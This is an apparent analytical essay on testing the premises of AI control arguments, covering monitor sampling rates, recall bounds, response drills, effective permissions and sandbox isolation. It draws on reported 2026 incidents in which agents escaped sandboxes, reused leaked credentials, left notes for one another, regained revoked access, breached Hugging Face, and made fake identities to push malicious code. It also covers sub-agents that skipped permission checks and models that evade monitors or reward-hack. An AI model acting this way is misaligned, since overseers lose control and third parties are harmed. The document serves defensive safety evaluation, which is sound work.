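3. Rank the others by a score.

The score is

(weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

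The probability is the chance that the defeater is correct. The impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the defeater proved wrong, and the effort is a relative estimate of the work needed to find out. In the paper's example, the first defeater was that past attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and the second was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With every weight set to 1, the first scored (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the second scored (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the defeater about undetected attacks ranked higher.

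Because the formula adds probability to impact, the larger of the two can dominate the score. In the fictional company's original argument, doubt about P1 has a probability of 0.10 and an impact of about 0.085, while doubt about P4 has a probability of 0.20 and an impact of about 0.019. If both need an effort of 0.5, P1 scores 0.37 and P4 scores 0.44. This puts P4 first, the opposite of what the company's own calculation showed. Barrett and colleagues noticed the difference in scale and recommended testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Their second step would also correct the order here, because a mistake in the settings could invalidate the tests of every other premise.

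### Whether to trust the numbers

Researchers have proposed many methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve for NASA and found that nine of them gave implausible results in at least one example. They couldn't test the other three in this way, because two lacked a worked example they could reproduce and the third had an example they couldn't adapt into a fair test.

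One common flaw was that strong evidence could hide a serious gap. If a method averages confidence over twenty hazards, good results for nineteen can produce a high average even if nobody has dealt with the twentieth. Another was that the result could depend on how the author divided up the argument. Averaging two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% with the same evidence. In a third example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

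Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods worked. Most papers offered only an example with a plausible answer. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, and another a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither showed that the numbers the methods produced were right. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

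Some researchers nevertheless consider numbers necessary. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that properly assessing a risk requires a quantitative measure of confidence in the claims about it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give one example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers were worried about the seals in cold weather.

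Bloomfield and Rushby originally recommended the product rule and the sum of doubts for Assurance 2.0, and Barrett and colleagues followed that recommendation. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because both usually give very low figures and take little account of how an argument works. They now choose a formula based on how the premises relate to one another. For three premises with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the result ranges from 0.55 under the sum of doubts to 0.997 if each premise independently supports the whole claim. A mistake about the argument's structure can therefore matter much more than a small error in the probabilities.

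They still consider it right to multiply the probabilities for a chain of steps, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The company's monitoring is partly such a chain, in which a session reaches the monitor, the monitor flags it and someone acts. The engineers should therefore estimate P5 for sessions that the monitor has flagged.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that most of the strange results came from applying arithmetic to unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check the logic and resolve the defeaters before anyone calculates confidence, so they would already have rejected an argument with one hopeless premise. This deals with the extreme cases, but it doesn't provide the experiments that Graydon and Holloway asked for, and the new method can also produce odd results. In one example, tests give 95% confidence in a claim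 and a separate analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5% if the two are independent. Multiplying by 90% confidence in their independence reduces the total to about 89.5%, which is less than the tests gave alone. That figure is too low, because the tests would still support the claim even if the two weren't independent.

### An order that survives bad numbers

The company can change the invented probabilities to see how much its ranking depends on them. If the other probabilities stay fixed, P1 stays ahead of P4 until confidence in P4 drops to about 0.2 or confidence in P1 rises to about 0.97. So the engineers should test P1 first even if they disagree about whether confidence in P4 should be 0.8 or 0.5. The order of P3, P5 and P6 is less certain because their results differ by less than 0.01.

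The company can set much of the order without estimating probabilities. A premise that appears in every minimal set supporting the claim comes before one that appears in only some, because refuting it leaves the claim with no support. Among premises in the same position, the company should usually test assumed ones before attested ones, and verified ones last unless the system has changed since the check. It should also do quick tests early, along with any test whose failure would force it to repeat others.

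For the company's current list, these rules give roughly this order:

1. **P1.** Every set contains it. Nobody has vouched for the settings of release 4.2, and a mismatch could invalidate later tests.
2. **P6.** The main claim needs it, nobody has checked it, and comparing the agent's accounts with the list should be quick.
3. **P8 and P7.** The main claim needs both. P8 has no evidence at all, while P7 at least has a design document. Testing P8 will take longest, so work on it should start immediately.
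4. **P9, P10, P2b and P5b.** These are all assumed, but they support only the weaker claim that the safeguards would stop most attempts. An engineer could test P10 in an afternoon by stopping a harmless session that has scheduled a job and checking whether the job still runs.
5. **P4.** It also supports only the weaker claim, and finding out whether the staged attacks are realistic could take the red team months.

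If the company relied only on the weaker claim, testing P4 would become a higher priority, because monitoring would then be one of two safeguards.

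## Testing what is assumed about monitors

A company can test most of its premises about monitoring by staging a harmless imitation of an attack and following it through the system. The imitation should appear in the log, the monitor should read and flag it, and someone should respond before a real attack would have done damage. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, so the company has to test them separately. It also has to check whether the imitation resembled a real attack.

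Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report relies on a similar chain for Claim 5.1, which is about catching a model that repeatedly tries to cause harm from inside the company. The chain's four steps are repeated attempts, a monitored setting, detection and a response by staff.

The claim covers only misalignment that is already known or appears in narrow contexts, and only harm that the company could reverse. It leaves out diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly poor work across many tasks. Covering only reversible harm makes the fourth step much easier, because these monitors review activity after it happens. Staff who respond late can still undo a bad code change, but they can't retrieve a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers. Anthropic deals with irreversible harm in a separate part of Claim 5.

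### Whether the log is complete

An engineer can compare the log with an independent record. Every request to a model uses a server, so the servers' count of requests should match the log's. If the servers handled 10,412 requests on a Tuesday and the log contains 10,398, at least 14 requests went unlogged and the premise is false. A match is weaker evidence, because both counts could miss requests from the same agents, and the counts would also agree if the log recorded each request but lost its contents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, mentions unlogged agents at Anthropic that ran with permission checks skipped.

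A log of alerts is harder to check, because it is empty both when the monitor is broken and when there is nothing to flag. Anthropic had this problem for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, when its classifiers for filtering biological-weapons content were off on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that one setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the classifiers and the logging of anything they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Reviewers received no alerts from this traffic, as would also have happened if every contractor had behaved well.

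A planted test could have found the fault on its first day. An engineer sends a harmless message that ought to trigger the classifier, then checks that the classifier blocks it and that the log records the flag. The engineer has to repeat this on every platform, so any platform missing from the company's list goes untested. Anthropic's February 2026 report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and a test plan based on that report would have left them out. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also considers other undiscovered gaps of this kind more likely than it did before.

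### Whether the monitor reads what is in the log

Having a monitor read everything is expensive, so companies often have it read a sample. The fictional company's audit found all 500 of its test sessions in the log, but it would have found them there even if the monitor had read only one session in four.

Suppose a monitor reads a random share *s* of sessions and an agent misbehaves in *k* of them. The chance that the monitor reads at least one of the harmful sessions is

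1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

According to the blog's summary, Anthropic used two monitors at the rates below. A completion is a single reply from a model, and extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The last two columns show the formula's results for 10 and 1,000 harmful sessions, assuming each contains one harmful item.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Reads at least one of 10 | Reads at least one of 1,000 |
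|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking from common agent tools | Completion only | All | 100% | 100% |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | 2% | 86% |
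| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 18% |

The number of attempts required by the first step of Claim 5.1 therefore depends heavily on the share of sessions the monitor reads. For the monitor to have a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful session, the model must misbehave in 11 sessions at the 25% rate, about 1,500 at 0.2% and about 15,000 at 0.02%. If a model makes "several" attempts, the monitor would probably read at least one of them at the 25% rate, but probably none at the two lower rates.

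*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one call from an incident of 100 tool calls, and that call might well look harmless.

Sampling single calls also separates evidence that may need to be read together. Anthropic has found attacks by customers, or through their accounts, that it could recognise only by looking across many requests over time. This is one of its reasons for moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. An internal agent could likewise spread a harmful plan over many ordinary-looking calls, and a monitor that read a random quarter of them might never see enough of the plan to flag it.

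Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits. About half of the text that its agents process reaches the monitor that reads both prompt and completion. It also says that the monitoring doesn't cover all agent use and that the system has simple weaknesses, which it describes only in the unredacted report. The rates date from July. Since then, Anthropic has extended monitoring to most other internal agent use, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An outsider would need the new rates to redo the table.

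Testing a sampling rate takes more effort when the rate is low. If engineers plant 200 marked sessions in traffic that the monitor supposedly samples at 25%, it should read about 50 of them, and a count of 10 would refute the stated rate. At 0.2%, the most likely count is zero, with a probability of about 67%, but a switched-off monitor would also give zero. To distinguish the two with 95% confidence, the engineers need about 1,500 marked sessions.

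Low coverage also limits what a company can conclude from a low rate of misbehaviour. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model working around safety classifiers and similar controls, which Anthropic says happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure leaves out cases the monitor read but missed, and it doesn't apply to unmonitored traffic.

### Whether the monitor flags what it reads

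To test recall, a company runs the monitor on staged attacks and counts the misses. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the monitor's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Sixty tests without a miss put an upper bound of about 5% on the monitor's miss rate. To lower that bound to 1%, the company needs about 300 tests without a miss, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000. These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test.

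Confidence bounds also require the tests to be independent, and red teams often produce many versions of one idea. The fictional company's monitor flagged 160 of 200 attacks. If all 200 were independent, the company could be 95% confident that recall was at least about 75%, which is above the 70% in P3. But suppose the red team had 20 ideas and wrote ten versions of each, and the monitor caught either all ten versions of an idea or none. The company then has only 20 independent results, 16 of them successes. The score is still 80%, but the lower bound drops to about 60%, so P3 would no longer count as verified.

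The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's review of the contractor chats. Claude Sonnet 5 searched everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, leaving 62 with neither explanation. According to The Next Web, staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

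Finding no misuse in 30 reviewed transcripts out of 378 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in about 9% of the full set, or roughly 35 transcripts. Anthropic conceded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and a dangerous request would attract little notice among transcripts full of staged ones. The company still considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument is reasonable but separate from the review's result, which also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed.

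A recall figure may also describe only part of a system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview described a test of the monitoring used during training. The test examples included reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well without doing the task as intended. The monitoring detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to have treated them as a severe problem. In the original version of 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it had run the monitoring on a "diverse set" of examples. Three days later it dropped the word "diverse" and corrected the passage to make clear that it had tested one key component, not the full system.

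The 90% recall figure stayed the same, but it now supported a narrower premise about only the tested component. Other components might catch hacks that it missed or discard some that it flagged, so the full system's recall could be higher or lower. The "Scope" column in the premise list should name the tested component.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* raises a similar problem with agent monitoring. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. After the monitors flag cases, a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to reviewers. Some filtering is unavoidable. If a monitor read 100,000 harmless sessions a week and wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, it would raise 500 false alarms, and a team with time for 50 could read at most a tenth of its alerts.

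Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 80% of the harmful sessions it reads, the filter keeps 75% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them. Staff then learn of only 54% of the harmful sessions the monitor reads. With a 25% sampling rate, the chance that they learn of at least one of 10 harmful sessions falls from 94% to about 77%. With a 0.2% rate, the chance that they learn of at least one of 1,000 falls from 86% to about 66%. A staged attack that goes through the whole pipeline tests all these stages together, which is why GovAI wants companies to publish the share that reaches human review.

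OpenAI uses a different measure, reporting that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if 20 of 100 harmful sessions are obvious, employees might flag 10 of them, while the monitor flags all 20 and misses the other 80. The monitor would then have flagged every session that employees did, but its recall would be only 20%.

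A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

Some monitors also rely on the premise that a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is trying to do. Anthropic doesn't accept this premise in general, because studies have found that models often leave important and unflattering information out of their reasoning. For Mythos Preview, it defends a weaker premise, that if the model doesn't write about a topic, it probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. If that is true, reading the reasoning would still help detect complicated plans, but not simple harmful acts that need little thought. Even this weaker premise is less secure for newer models, because AISI found that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

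Training can undermine a monitor too. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour. Anthropic reports that it doesn't train its models directly against its monitors. However, an error gave the scoring software access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes in one stage of Mythos Preview's training, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this changed how the model reasons. A company that cites its monitor's recall figures should therefore list "training has not taught the model to evade this monitor" as a premise and check its training records for similar errors.

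### Whether the test cases resemble real misbehaviour

P4, the premise that the staged attacks resemble what a model would do, is the hardest of the monitoring premises to test, because nobody has a representative collection of real attacks. The best available evidence is misbehaviour found in real use after the red team finished. An engineer can check whether the staged attacks included anything similar and then run the monitor on the real case. A single incident unlike anything in the test set shows that the set was incomplete.

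Anthropic has had such incidents. It noticed the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview during internal use in complex settings, not in its evaluations. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Those checks examined the models rather than the monitors, but a team that didn't expect a type of misbehaviour when it tested its models probably didn't include it in its staged attacks either.

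The company has since added evaluations that target the behaviour seen in those incidents, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution. They should reveal whether a new model repeats that behaviour, but even if it doesn't, the next incident may be different. Anthropic accepts that finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult. Comparing the tests with real incidents is also limited because it can only include incidents that somebody noticed, and the attacks that a monitor handles worst are the least likely to be noticed.

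A staged attack can also be easier to catch than a real one. In several of Anthropic's tests of covert behaviour, the model's instructions give it a secret task to carry out without revealing it. Anthropic points out that this may make the model more likely to mention the secret. A model with a hidden goal of its own would have no such text to repeat, so a monitor that does well on these tests might do worse in practice. Staged attacks can also be too hard to catch. Anthropic considered one of its tests of training monitoring unrealistically difficult because it gave the attacker feedback that a model in training doesn't get.

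A monitor's score on the red team's examples will also be too high if its developers adjusted it until it caught them. thezvi similarly argues that having an answer to each of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report is good evidence about unexpected dangers only if the company hadn't prepared for those eight in particular. The fictional company could keep 50 of its attacks from the monitor's developers and use them only for the final test. This would show whether the monitor catches new examples from the same red team, but not whether it catches kinds of attack the red team never thought of.

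The company can at least work out how much its recall estimate depends on P4. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of attacks like the red team's and 30% of other attacks. If half of a model's real attacks were unlike the red team's, overall recall would be 55%. Recall would stay above 70% only if such attacks made up less than a fifth. Nobody knows the true share, so the company should report its recall as 80% on the attacks it tested and leave P4 marked as assumed.

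### Whether someone acts in time

Testing P5a, the company's premise that a reviewer stops every flagged session within 15 minutes, requires a drill. Engineers plant staged attacks at random times, including nights and weekends, and measure how long each one runs before someone stops it. The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are staged, because they might then respond faster than usual and would take the alert more seriously. If an attack planted at 3 a.m. runs for hours, P5a is refuted for overnight sessions. If engineers stage 60 attacks and reviewers stop all of them within 15 minutes, up to about 5% of real alerts could still take longer.

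An average response time would be misleading here, because the argument depends on the slowest responses and the fastest attacks. If reviewers usually take six minutes but take an hour on one alert in twenty, an attack that needs half an hour would have a one in twenty chance of success. The measurement also has to start when the agent acts, not when the alert reaches a reviewer, because the agent gains time if the monitor runs in batches or the alert waits in a queue. GovAI asks companies to publish the full interval between an attack and its detection.

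In real incidents this interval has been far longer than 15 minutes. After US Representative Greg Casar questioned Anthropic about its cybersecurity incidents, his office noted in a follow-up letter that the earliest occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office concluded that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi raised a similar doubt about the Risk Report's general assurance that monitoring would reveal misbehaving models, asking whether a company that had missed these events could be sure it would notice.

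The incidents show that the third step of Claim 5.1 can fail for months where monitoring is sparse. They occurred during cybersecurity tests, so they don't refute the claim for an ordinary coding agent whose reasoning a monitor reads in full. Anthropic would have a stronger reply if it published how long staged attacks took to detect on each type of traffic.

A reviewer can also open an alert promptly and dismiss it. thezvi doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If the two look the same, detecting one attempt won't lead anyone to act, and the fourth step of Claim 5.1 fails even though the first three succeeded. The company can test this by mixing staged attacks with ordinary alerts and counting how many of the attacks reviewers escalate. GovAI wants companies to report this figure too.

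P5b, the premise that no session can do serious damage within 15 minutes of a flag, needs a different test. A red team tries to do serious damage as quickly as it can in a copy of the company's systems. If it succeeds in four minutes, P5b is false. If its best attempt takes 40 minutes, P5b could still be false, because the agent might be faster than the red team.

Hiring more reviewers won't prevent damage that takes only seconds. The company would have to hold the most dangerous actions until a monitor had approved them, which would slow the agent down. For those actions, the argument would then depend almost entirely on the monitor's recall rather than on anyone responding in time, because a harmful action that the monitor approved would go ahead at once.

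## Testing what is assumed about permissions and isolation

If the monitor misses an attack, the fictional company relies on confinement. Confinement holds only if the agent has no permissions beyond those listed (P6), the sandbox has no unlisted route out (P7), and the listed permissions and routes are harmless (P8). The company has tested none of these premises, and similar ones failed at three real organisations in 2026. Sub-agents at Anthropic ran with their permission checks switched off. OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At AISI, agents under test targeted real people over an internet connection that the institute had deliberately left open.

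### Instructions, permissions and reach

The sentence "The agent has no internet access" could mean that the agent is instructed in its prompt not to use the internet, that company policy forbids it, or that the network blocks the agent's access. Only a working block confines an agent that is trying to cause harm.

Instructions affect behaviour. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's production prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the figure doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. A control argument can't rely on this reduction anyway, because the argument has to hold even if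 the model ignores its instructions.

A prompt can also describe the environment wrongly. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, Claude models reached other organisations' systems although, according to their prompts, they had no internet access. A misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have made the models doubt that the systems they found were real. It now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Better information might not have prevented the attacks, though. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

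### How effective permissions grow

Companies sometimes widen an agent's official permissions on purpose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. An agent's effective permissions can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them.

Shared credentials are one way isolation can fail. OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used this credential to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. Agents that were supposed to work separately could therefore communicate. They later found credentials outside the company too, including 14 in a public dataset that were for Hugging Face accounts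 and so would not have appeared on a list of OpenAI's own keys.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks. The company wasn't logging or monitoring this employee's AI use, so the sub-agents ran unmonitored too. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff learned about the sub-agents only because the jobs were missing.

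Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. In the fictional company's terms, P2b and P6 failed in the same session, which would leave even the company's weaker claim unsupported. The two failures had unrelated causes, and an official list of the agent's permissions would have revealed neither cause.

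To work out effective permissions, an engineer has to follow each permission to whatever it leads to:

1. List the accounts, keys and tools that the agent starts with.
2. List everything that these can read, change or start.
3. Add any keys found there, any sub-agents that the agent can start, and any service that will act on its requests.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

Suppose the fictional company's agent has read access to the whole codebase, and an old build script there contains a key to the company's package server. The key allows uploads, and the company's live systems install software from that server. The official list shows that the agent has read-only access to this code, but the agent can use the key to change the live systems. P6 is therefore false, even though each setting works as its owner intended.

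This search covers only access that comes from known settings. An agent that discovers a new flaw may gain much more access. OpenAI warns that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately.

### Checking permissions

The first check is an inventory, in which an engineer compares the company's list of agents and accounts with the accounts that exist on its systems. During its response in July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Regularly comparing existing accounts with a staff-approved list could have exposed accounts like these. The inventory also needs a source other than the monitor. Anthropic's sub-agents would have been missing from any inventory based on monitoring logs, but the cluster's record of running programs might have included them.

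The next check compares the described configuration with the running one. The engineer writes down the expected value of each setting, and a program reads the actual values from the running sandbox rather than from its setup file, because a person or an agent may have changed the settings since setup. Checking only a sample of runs can miss a rare error. If one run in 100 starts with a wrong setting, a check of 20 random runs has only about an 18% chance of including a bad one. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

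Comparing actual settings with intended ones can't reveal that the intended settings were a bad idea. On 7 July 2026, AISI described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. The internet connection involved in its incident later that month was open on purpose, so a search for departures from the intended settings would not have flagged it.

Companies also need to know whether they can take access away. In a revocation drill, an engineer withdraws a test agent's key, then checks that the key and any others the agent obtained with it have stopped working, and that the agent can't get a new one.

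The last of these caused OpenAI the most trouble. On 5 July, the company took the package service offline and revoked the agents' credentials after finding that agents had gained administrator control of the service. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet through the rebuilt service. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A drill that tested only the revoked credentials would have missed both problems. The fictional company could plant a harmless spare key in a location its agent can write to, then check whether the clean-up removes it.

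### What isolation assumes

P7 depends on several narrower premises, and P8 adds another about how the agent uses its access. The table gives the strongest practical check for each.

| Premise | Strongest practical check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The running configuration matches the design | Test: compare them before each run | Whether the design is safe |
| The network rules allow no direct route out | Proof: a program can examine every case that a fixed set of rules covers | Whether the network enforces those rules |
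| No service within reach will pass the agent's requests to the outside | Test: try to contact a company-owned server through each service | Flaws that let a service do more than its designers intended |
| The software has no known flaws | Test: compare its versions with published lists of flaws | Flaws published after the check |
| The software has no unknown flaws | Proof for a few small components; for the rest, attack tests and watching | Flaws that the attackers in the test didn't find |
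| Separate sessions share no storage | Test: leave a marker in one session and look for it from another | Places that nobody thought of as storage |
| The agent uses its permitted access only for its task | Watching | Whatever the monitor misses |

To test whether a sandbox blocks outbound connections, an engineer runs a harmless program inside it that tries to contact a company-owned server outside. If the message arrives, the sandbox has a route out. If nothing arrives, the engineer must also send a message from an ordinary machine to confirm that the server can receive messages, because a broken server would receive nothing even if the sandbox had a route out.

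Testing direct connections is not enough, so P7 has to cover routes that pass through other services. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package service. A test of direct connections that day would have found them blocked. The agent was allowed to use the package service, and the service was allowed to download packages from the internet.

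Shared storage is hard to rule out for a similar reason. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, it also erased the agents' message board. The agents soon made a new one from a different feature of the same service. A marker test that checked only for shared files would have missed the new board.

Patching fixes only known flaws. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine beneath their container by using an operating-system flaw that was already public. Comparing software versions with a list of known flaws could have caught that flaw, but not the ones in the package service, which nobody had reported yet.

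To look for unknown flaws, Anthropic asks evaluators to let the model under test attack its own sandbox. The model studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. A successful escape refutes P7, while a failed attempt is weaker evidence because the model may have found a way out and kept it secret. The company can partly address this by using several different models as attackers and recording their actions from outside the sandbox.

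An agent may be able to learn a lot from inside a sandbox, even one with no route out. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can learn this much may also be able to tell a drill from ordinary work.

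### OpenAI's evaluations

The OpenAI incident happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Agents that couldn't solve their tasks began looking for the answers online. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after a security alert the day before.

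OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, so a premise list could have marked P7 as verified even though it was false. The attack relied on flaws unknown at the time, which a test based on known flaws would not have revealed. The scope column for P7 should therefore name the attacks that the testers tried.

OpenAI also had earlier evidence against the premise. On 26 May, during training, agents used the package service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around then. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages through the service, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. The service had been a route to the internet for about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.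 OpenAI has since written stricter rules for halting such runs.

The evaluation gave agents a reason to try to escape. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable. This should reduce escape attempts, but a control argument can't depend on this reduction.

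OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these evaluations, so monitoring did not make up for the failure of isolation. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is encouraging but probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this type of behaviour.

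### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. AISI ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs, with internet access on so that agents could download tools and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, none of which involved an escape.

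| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of scope in about 21% of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

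In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The maintainer's caution was not one of AISI's safeguards, so a control argument for the tests could not have included it.

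No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The equivalents of P6 and P7 may well have been true throughout, but P8 failed. AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet for their task and leave real people alone. It hadn't instructed them to, because this seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had also judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. P8 can become false without any change to the sandbox, because a more capable agent can do more with the same connection.

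In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor on the evaluation as it ran.

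### What the follow-up checks covered

All three organisations investigated afterwards, and each check supports a narrower conclusion than "the sandbox is secure".

| Check | What it covered | What it found | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandbox review | Transcripts of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models | Misconfigurations that models had made use of, but no breach of the boundary in runs that used its sandbox tooling | Outside evaluators' environments and ordinary work by internal agents |
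| AISI's review of the incident | All 122 runs, with automated scanning and expert reading | 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs | Earlier evaluations, which AISI decided to audit separately |
| OpenAI's investigation | The agents' activity, past training and evaluation runs, and the security of the research environment | Several failed controls and earlier signs of the same behaviour | Flaws that its own models and staff did not find |

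Anthropic's review is the most direct evidence about a sandbox boundary. None of the misconfigurations led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox, and the company is working to fix them. But Anthropic searched for escapes that had happened, so the review shows that models did not break the boundary in those runs, as far as the automated monitors could tell, and not that they couldn't have. To test whether models can break it, Anthropic is separately having pre-release models attack the software that isolates its sandboxes. The misconfigurations also mean that the premise "the running configuration matches the design" was false in some runs, even though the review did not refute P7.

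Anthropic now has controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the permission incident, in which sub-agents skipped their permission checks. But it acknowledged in its August report that its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. While those gaps remained, a similar accident with a different cause could have gone unnoticed until something broke.

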